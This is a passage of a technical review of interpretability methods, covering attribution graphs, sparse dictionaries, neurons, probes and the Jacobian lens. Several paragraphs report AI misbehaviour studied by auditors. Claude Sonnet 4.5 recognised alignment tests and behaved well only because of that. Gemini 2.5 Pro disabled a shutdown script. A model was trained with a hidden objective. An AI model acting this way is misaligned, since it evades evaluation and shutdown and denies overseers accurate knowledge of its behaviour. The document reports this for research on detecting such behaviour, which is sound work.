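Arora and colleagues' pipeline and the one in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automate more of the process, from computing the graph to checking the result. But people fixed the sequence of steps in advance in both, as they did in Patel and colleagues' method.

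An AI agent that replaced the researcher would also have to choose the prompts, notice surprising results, and design the next experiment. The joint review listed this as an open problem in 2025. The pipelines show that language models can handle the routine parts, but they are weak evidence about the other parts. Patel and colleagues tested only one small model, Gemma 2 2B, mostly on questions with a known answer. But GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025, and today's best models would probably do better, especially if given each feature's connections and position as well as its description.

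### Long prompts and reasoning

Most published graphs cover short prompts, but modern models often generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. With the largest Haiku CLT, the graph for a 10,000-token reasoning trace would have 2.35 million feature nodes, 500 times as many as for a 20-token prompt. It would have more than a trillion possible edges, 250,000 times as many as for the short prompt.

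The computation grows almost as quickly. Each node needs its own backward pass, and each pass covers a longer text. Researchers can stop after the most influential nodes, but the limit of 7,500 that Hanna and Ameisen used would include only 0.3% of the nodes in this example. That may be enough if only a few positions matter. The joint review lists as open questions whether this is the case and whether graphs can scale to thousands of tokens.

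A single graph also explains only one step of a reasoning trace. Everything the model has already written counts as part of the prompt, so the graph may show that the answer "42" came from a "42" a few lines earlier. To explain that earlier number, researchers need another graph, and possibly a long chain of them.

### New models and closed models

Each dictionary is trained for one model, so researchers have to at least partly start again whenever a new model comes out. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and its dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, nine months later. Even a chat version of an existing model needs further work. *Qwen-Scope* mostly covers base models, and in June 2026 *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a separate set of SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. The set covers only some layers of the largest, which has 8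 billion parameters.

Starting from an older dictionary reduces the training needed, but researchers still have to check whether the old labels fit and whether the circuits they found still exist. Automated labelling is relatively cheap. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated $200 per million features, so labelling 30 million would cost $6,000. Repeating the interventions and carefully studying individual graphs takes much longer.

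Outside researchers cannot train dictionaries for many of the most capable models, because training requires access to a model's internal activity. American AI companies generally keep the weights of their best models private, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes. Only those companies, or people they give access to, can build attribution graphs for these models or check published ones.

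Open weights solve this problem only for groups with enough hardware. When Goodfire released its SAEs for DeepSeek R1, it also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly, because most independent researchers would struggle to run the model. Those researchers can look up what a feature responds to, but they still can't trace a new prompt or test an explanation by intervening.

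## Are learned features the right units?

Covering every layer is worth the effort only if the features reveal something about the model. But a dictionary's features also depend on how it was trained, including its random starting weights, size and sparsity penalty. If a second training run produces different features, part of any attribution graph may reflect the dictionary rather than the model.

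### Same data, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Similar disagreements appeared in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty were more stable than the newer TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

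A feature without a match in the second dictionary isn't necessarily spurious. Suppose the activity for some quantity lies in a plane and points in every direction equally often. Three features 120 degrees apart can rebuild any vector in that plane. The same three features rotated by 60 degrees can do so with the same average error and sparsity. Training with two different seeds could produce these two sets, and no feature in one would be closer than 60 degrees to any feature in the other, even though both describe the same plane.

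Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for something like this. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. Stable features accounted for most of the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity and most of the features' effect on its predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. In a synthetic model with known features, SAEs trained from different random seeds learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into different directions.

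The 30% figure therefore probably overstates how much an explanation would change with another seed. It is still a reason to distrust an explanation that depends on one rare feature, at least until someone finds that feature in a second dictionary. Both studies concern SAEs, so they don't show how similar the attribution graphs from two separately trained CLTs would be.

### Bigger dictionaries, narrower features

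Dictionary size is a separate problem, because the training loss sets no limit on splitting features into narrower ones. Suppose the activity for "during" is $d + 0.3a$ in texts about wars and $d + 0.3b$ in texts about medicine, where $d$, $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. A single feature along $d$ leaves a squared error of 0.09 on each kind of text. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each kind, which removes the error while still using one active feature at a time. The sparsity penalty depends only on the active features, not on dictionary size, so nothing in the loss favours the general concept.

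*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) examined this by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some added information the smaller SAE had missed, while others could only replace features it already had. Many features in the larger SAE were also combinations. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Since the smaller SAE was incomplete and many of the larger one's features could be divided further, neither has much claim to be the correct list of features.

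### Features of an untrained network

A more basic check is to run the same methods on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the automated scores for feature labels do not distinguish such a model from a trained one.

Even a transformer with random weights tends to turn the same word into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn a direction for that word, and a language model can label the direction correctly. A good label score shows that the feature matches a pattern in the text, but not that the network learned to do anything with the pattern.

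Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues note in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that SAEs, probing classifiers and even some causal analyses can give plausible explanations of random networks. They compare such results to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives.

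The main defence of learned features is that an explanation can pass a causal test even if its units are imperfect. An untrained model doesn't answer "Austin", so swapping Texas features for California ones couldn't change its answer to "Sacramento". Birardi and Paulo's state swaps included the kind of control Méloux and colleagues ask for, and the random features never produced the new answer.

These tests involved groups of features. Another dictionary might divide "Texas" into three features instead of five, and the whole group could still have the same effect. Claims about the steps of a computation are therefore safer than claims about individual features or the exact weights between them.

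### The case for going back to neurons

Researchers could also study MLP neurons directly, without dictionaries. Cammarata, who helped make the original case against neurons in *Zoom In*, argued in October 2026 that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence. *Zoom In* described a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and found no property that the two had in common. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). *Zoom In* also showed a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

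He proposes that most apparently mixed neurons come from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related offshoots as it develops. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its meanings were unrelated.

The two theories predict different things for small networks. Under superposition, a network with fewer neurons should pack more unrelated concepts into each one. Cammarata trained updated versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that the smaller networks' neurons were coarser but not more arbitrary. For example, a smaller network might have one neuron for all cars instead of several for particular kinds. In the updated network, he considers 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none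 in the original.

These results come from an image model. For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models usually compute a product,

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two directions that the neuron reads from the residual stream, and SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so a neuron can be strongly active with either sign, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

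The 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included. For example, one neuron activates most strongly for the *Titanic*, but also activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns against taking any single score too literally.

### Testing neurons for sparsity and meaning

In November 2026, Goodfire published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each forward pass raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, though some were polysemantic.

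Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A second model could use a description to predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage, but this task was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. A model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

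inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. For Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families, though by much less in some of them.

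For someone reading a circuit, the number of active units matters more than the share that are active. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active features per token, about a thousandth of the 286,000 active neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model. This comparison overstates the CLT's advantage, because the CLT leaves over a fifth of the MLP outputs unexplained. Most of the neurons may also be irrelevant to any one answer, since they have to support the model's predictions in general.

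The 92.2% also excludes part of Goodfire's own test model. Tigges and colleagues did not alter the model's shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts selected for each token. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed about 12% of them to keep its loss within the same limit.

### What a neuron writes

A neuron may seem less coherent when judged by the texts that activate it than by what it contributes to the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel, traditionally attributed to John. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", a word that its automated description doesn't mention.

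Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

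All this makes single neurons look much more useful than they did in 2023, but it doesn't show that whole models are now easy to understand, which is the claim critics have mostly attacked. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes several of them. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

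testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on, and suggests trying the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This seems the most useful of the objections, because experiments could settle it. Learned features did badly on the harmful request written in scrambled letters, and it would be worth knowing whether neuron descriptions do any better.

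### The same circuit without a dictionary

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that features from both CLTs and PLTs were more interpretable than thresholded neurons, a baseline that counts only neurons above a certain activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that this leaves out the simplest comparison, running the same tracing algorithm with neurons in place of CLT features. A neuron's activation isn't the same as its influence on the answer, but Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active, so thresholding may be a fairer baseline than this difference suggests.

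Arora and colleagues, working with the research lab Transluce, compared SAE features with neurons on the subject–verb agreement tests of Marks and colleagues. They argue that earlier studies put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways.

Those studies had used the entries of the MLP's output vector as "neurons", but these come after the second matrix has mixed the real neurons together. In Llama 3.1 8B, using the real neurons made circuits about 100 times smaller. This probably explains much of the gap that Marks and colleagues reported between neurons and features.

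The other disadvantage came from integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used a method called RelP, which needs one backward pass through a copy of the model with frozen attention patterns and normalisation, much like the local replacement model. They tested the circuits it found in the original model. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form, and removing those neurons almost eliminated the preference. SAE circuits with the same accuracy were no smaller.

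Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question. The software selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that included "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead.

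Researchers have now found the two-step explanation with CLT features in Haiku, transcoder features in Gemma, and neurons in Llama, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a particular dictionary. The results are not completely independent, since Arora and colleagues knew which groups to look for when they chose their 23 neurons. But the interventions still changed the answers as expected, except that intervening on the group labelled "state" had no effect on the top answer.

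Using neurons instead of learned features changes only the first of the four steps, decomposition. Researchers still have to describe the neurons, connect them and test the result. They don't have to train dictionaries, whose features depend on seed and size, and they avoid error nodes for MLPs. But RelP also freezes attention patterns, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does, and the 257 neurons for one short question still need grouping. *ADAG*, by the same researchers, later automated the grouping.

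### Taking the weights apart

A neuron is only one way to divide up an MLP, and it is no help with attention. Parameter decomposition divides the model's weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. An extra term contains whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the parts always add up to the original weights.

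Countless sums would satisfy this equation. The method trains for one where each input needs as few subcomponents as possible and removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. Earlier versions tested random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues train against the most damaging ones, which is a much stricter requirement. Suppose 100 subcomponents seem unnecessary for a text, but half of them raise a logit by 0.1 each and half lower it by 0.1 each. Removing each with probability one half typically changes the logit by about 0.5, because most of the effects cancel. An adversary would remove only the 50 that raise it, lowering the logit by 5.

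The same rules discourage feature splitting. Suppose a matrix contains the operation $uv^T$ once, and training splits it into one copy for texts about war and another for texts about medicine. If both were full copies, they would add up to twice the original. Half copies would add up correctly, but the model would need both on every text, so the split would have no benefit. Transcoders can split features more freely because their features don't have to add up to the model's weights.

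Bushnaq and colleagues report less splitting than in transcoders, similar interpretability, and a better tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy under standard training. The method also works on attention, where its subcomponents usually span several heads. In one case, a query-side subcomponent responds to certain forms of "to be", and together with a key-side subcomponent it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Ordinary attribution graphs leave out this kind of matching. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

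Labelling, attribution graphs and interventions can also be used with subcomponents. Unlike a learned feature, each subcomponent is part of one of the model's own weight matrices, so it can't skip a layer as the faulty CLT did when it learned a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues leave open whether a large network has a single correct set of mechanisms.

The obstacle is scale. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Gemma 2 2B, which already has a full CLT, is about 40 times larger, and Kimi K2 Thinking is about 15,000 times larger.

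In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), who co-wrote the decomposition paper, points out that the MLPs in that small model had fewer active subcomponents than neurons. One would expect more subcomponents than neurons if many concepts shared each neuron. She also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, though she still expects something like it in the residual stream, where space is much tighter. If she is right, neurons could replace transcoder features, but researchers would still need learned directions to describe what the stream contains at a given layer.

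### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers avoid the need to untangle a finished model. During training, Gao and colleagues (2025) force most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a neuron that reads a stream of 4,096 numbers has about four inputs. For a given task, they then remove every part of the model that the task doesn't need, and what remains can be small enough to read in full.

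Here the units are the model's own neurons and the individual numbers in its residual stream, and the connections are the weights that remain. Labelling and testing stay the same. The main gain is in the connections, because researchers don't have to separate a few useful virtual weights from a huge number of accidental ones.

At a given size, making a model's weights sparser makes it worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Also, without a way to link weight-sparse models to ordinary ones, studying a small, readable model reveals little about how Claude or Gemma handles the same task. Gao and colleagues had preliminary results on making this link.

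Developers may be moving towards sparser models anyway. Arora and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts designs, which companies adopt for efficiency, already use only some of their neurons for each token. But inneratom-ai found that this design can make neurons look more selective than they are. In two such models, neurons responded to a narrow range of tokens largely because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective.

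## What has the method shown in large models, and do cheaper methods do as well?

The strongest results in a large model come from the March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the Dallas example. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Each example is evidence that a mechanism exists in one context, but it may not operate in others.

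### Two steps to Austin

Haiku could have completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by recalling a similar sentence from its training data. Swapping Texas features for California ones, which changed the answer to "Sacramento", is one piece of evidence against this. Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed each group of features in turn:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model named other state capitals.
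- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

If the model had only memorised the sentence, weakening "Dallas" might have made "Austin" less likely, but we would not expect another state's capital to replace it. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any of these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

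The California features came from the graph for a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, so the swap also shows that features found on one prompt can play the same role in another. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

### Planning a rhyme

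Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that the model improvised, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, where features for the sound and features for the meaning would both promote "rabbit".

The graph showed that important features were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

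To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this change at each position in the text, and it affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. Changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it, so the model used the plan to construct the line.

This result is better evidence for the method than the Dallas result, because the graph contradicted the researchers' expectations and the later experiments supported the graph. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the dictionary had no feature for the planned word or the model did not plan.

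### Does planning grow with model size?

In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in open models of different sizes. Earlier studies had mostly trained classifiers to predict a model's future words from its present activity. Hanna and Ameisen consider this insufficient evidence of planning, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has predictable output but doesn't need a plan.

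They require an internal representation of a future word that causes the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). For example, a model reading "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" might already represent "Austin". This would count as backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

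Their simplest tests use grammar. In the earlier example, the model has to choose "an" because it will then write "accountant". In another, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because one dog remains. They ran these tests on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and measured recall, which is how often the model predicted a particular word when that word was needed.

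All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", the more common article, but only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.8 for "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and the two mid-sized models did progressively better with size. Smaller models could often do the arithmetic in the dog example but still produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so they lacked the ability to use the answer before writing it.

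Strengthening the features for the planned word made the models better at choosing "an", as in the "accountant" example, but strengthening random features did not. Setting the planning features to zero made models that had chosen correctly worse at this choice. Both changes had almost no effect when the correct article was "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had planning features, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

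The results for poetry were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines on 43 topics, all written by a language model so that the test models could not have memorised them. The larger Qwen models found a rhyme more than half the time, and the models often identified the rhyming sound in advance. But unlike Haiku, even the large ones seldom planned backwards from a particular word. When the researchers steered the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, both kinds of planning appeared and increased with model size.

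The rabbit example may therefore be weak evidence of how other models write poems. But the two studies are hard to compare, because Haiku's size is not public and they used different dictionaries. As with Haiku, a model can also seem to have no plan because the dictionary lacks a feature for it.

### A simple probe for harmful intent

Tracing a plan requires knowing what caused what. Many practical questions are simpler, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful. The usual tool for these is a linear probe, which gives the model's activity $x$ a score:

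$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

Researchers train the probe's direction $w$ and offset $b$ on examples labelled "harmful" or "harmless". They don't need a dictionary, and the probe has only one weight for each dimension of the activity.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared such probes with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected the SAE to do better on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary probe on this model has 3,584 weights and could learn accidental patterns in the training data, whereas a sparse probe, which uses only a few SAE features, should have to rely on the relevant concepts.

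The researchers trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards, and used two of them only in the test. They also made harmless requests look harmful. For example, a training prompt might ask how many words a dangerous request contained, while a test prompt might ask for the request in capital letters.

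The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Sparse probes, which combine several features, nearly matched the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

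Another of their experiments is more worrying for feature-based methods in general. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, so the probe could use every feature. Using the reconstruction made almost no difference on the training data, but on unfamiliar prompts the score fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with an SAE that had been through the extra training. With a fall of 0.048, the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 wrongly, instead of fewer than one in 1,000. Some of the information about harmful intent was evidently in the part of the activity that the SAE failed to reconstruct, which becomes an error node in an attribution graph.

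Other groups got similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many datasets, and the SAE probes rarely did better. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say that promising early results misled them several times, and that the SAE probes' advantage disappeared each time they found a strong enough method to compare with.

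Smith and colleagues decided to give research on SAEs lower priority. The probing results alone would not have persuaded them, but SAEs had also done poorly at removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They also doubted that transcoders and crosscoders would transform the field any time soon, though they did not test either on the probing task.

### Was it a fair test?

Marks, who led the earlier work on sparse feature circuits, replied that even a perfect SAE might have lost the comparison. The sparse probe could use only a few features, and a few clear concepts might not capture what the data's labellers meant by "harmful intent". If a prompt could count as harmful for any of 200 reasons, each with its own feature, a probe limited to 20 features would miss most of those reasons, even if all 200 features were correct.

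Smith and colleagues had considered this explanation. They also suggested that the SAE might lack some necessary features, or might represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones. They could not tell which explanation was right and suspected a mixture.

Marks's objection is persuasive for the sparse probes, but it doesn't explain the loss in the reconstruction, where the probe had no limit on the number of features. Marks accepts that poor reconstruction is a fair criticism of SAEs. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is the kind of task people want these tools for, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause.

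The linear probe also benefited from the SAE in this comparison. While preparing the data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating the two classes responded to question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training either kind of probe. Without the SAE, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and failed on new prompts.

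### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team described its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The paper recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first, moving to more complicated ones only if those fail.

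In 2024 the team judged its SAEs mainly by how well they balanced sparsity against reconstruction error, which it later regretted. Nobody could say what a given reduction in error would allow researchers to do. The team learned much more from practical tests such as the one on harmful intent.

Its main example of the new approach is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests. The auditors calculated a direction $v$ for "this is a test" and subtracted it from the model's activity:

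$$x' = x - \alpha v$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With this change, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAE features did no better, although researchers had hoped that dictionaries would provide cleaner directions.

Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's written reasoning and change the prompt, without examining its internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read its reasoning. The model seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt clearly said that shutdown did, the model always complied.

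One objection is that the most important discoveries often come from research with no immediate use. Google DeepMind concedes that this may be true and that part of the field should continue such research, but it expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it. It also acknowledges that whether a method is simple depends on what a laboratory already has. Most of the effort in computing an attribution graph goes into training the cross-layer transcoders, so a team that already has them can compute one easily, and DeepMind thinks this should be a standard step for such a team.

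### Finding what nobody was looking for

A dictionary can suggest something new, whereas a probe can only find something that a researcher has already thought of and collected examples of. Supporters and critics both accept this as the main strength of SAEs. The planned "rabbit" is one example. Google DeepMind lists others, including the discovery of a hidden goal and features that indicate whether a model knows about a person.

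The hidden goal came from an exercise in which one group of researchers trained a model to pursue a secret objective and others had to find it. SAEs helped, but Marks later pointed out that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Similarly, Kantamneni and colleagues found the accidental patterns in datasets without an SAE, by looking at the texts that scored highest on a linear probe.

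These results show that the tasks were easier than they first seemed, but the alternatives also have requirements. Searching training data requires access to it, and even a company that has the data may not know which of billions of documents caused a behaviour. The probe also needed a labelled dataset.

Marks thinks unexpected discoveries account for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He sees more value in cases where researchers know what they want to change but have no data that isolates it. In the work on sparse feature circuits, for example, a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed the features related to gender, without needing biographies in which gender and profession varied independently. But deleting gendered words from the text worked well. Marks takes this as a sign that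 the example was too easy, and still expects removing features to help where no list of words would be enough. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would be common, because researchers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

Individual neurons are also an alternative to SAEs for this exploratory role. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open models by the texts that activate them and by what they contribute to the output, without training anything. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering the models with them worked about as well as steering with trained methods. The neurons also helped explain why some attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge had failed, since most of the forgetting methods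 tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

### Turning activity into text

Some newer tools describe model activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activity vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

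The method resembles an SAE with sentences in place of active features, so its output needs no labeling afterwards. Anthropic used it in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents without it. They could succeed even without the training data that semantic search requires.

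However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could include a false detail that helps the second copy or does not affect the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced another tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which lists the words a model seems ready to use at a given layer. It builds on an older and very cheap technique called the logit lens. A model normally calculates its logits from the residual stream after the last layer, $h_L$:

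$$\text{logits} = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

Here $W_U$ is the output matrix and "norm" is the usual rescaling. The logit lens puts the stream from an earlier layer, $h_\ell$, into the same formula. This works badly if later layers change the stream's directions.

The J-lens estimates that change. For many positions in many texts, researchers calculate a Jacobian, which records how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ would affect the end of the model's computation. They average these into one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$, and use it to translate the earlier stream before reading it. In outline:

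$$\text{lens}_\ell = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output matrix takes the score for "the" from the first and the score for "Texas" from the second. At a middle layer, the model represents Texas as (1, 0), and later layers usually turn this into (0.1, 0.8). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "the" a score of 1 and "Texas" a score of 0. The J-lens gives them 0.1 and 0.8, so it identifies the concept correctly.

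The J-lens is much smaller than a dictionary. For Gemma 2 2B, it has one matrix for each of the 26 layers, or about 138 million numbers in total, compared with 67 billion for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features. *JLence*, an independent reproduction, runs the method on a single Mac with models of up to 9 billion parameters.

### What the J-lens shows

In Anthropic's experiments, the lens typically finds a small, changing set of words for the concepts the model is working with. Many of these words are neither in the recent text nor about to appear in the output. The researchers call this part of the model's activity the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately, as opposed to the unconscious processes that control posture or breathing.

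The comparison comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small amount of information widely available for reporting and reasoning while most processing remains automatic. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) reports that the J-space passed tests for all five properties that Anthropic's researchers took from this theory. The researchers had selected the J-space for only one of these properties, that the model can put its contents into words, so the results for the other four are more interesting.

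According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, the researchers' intervention in one experiment disrupted a model's ability to report that a text was in Spanish or reason with that fact, but not its automatic use of the fact in processing the language. The model therefore seems to have at least two routes for using the same information, and the J-lens reveals only one of them. This result does not directly address whether the model has experiences. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss that question in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their exchanges with Anthropic before publication led to further experiments.

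### What the J-lens leaves out

The J-lens, like a dictionary for a single layer, can show that "Texas" is present but not what produced it or what depends on it. A researcher would need interventions to find out, and the lens doesn't list connections to test. An attribution graph lists them and also includes features for things that no single word describes, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

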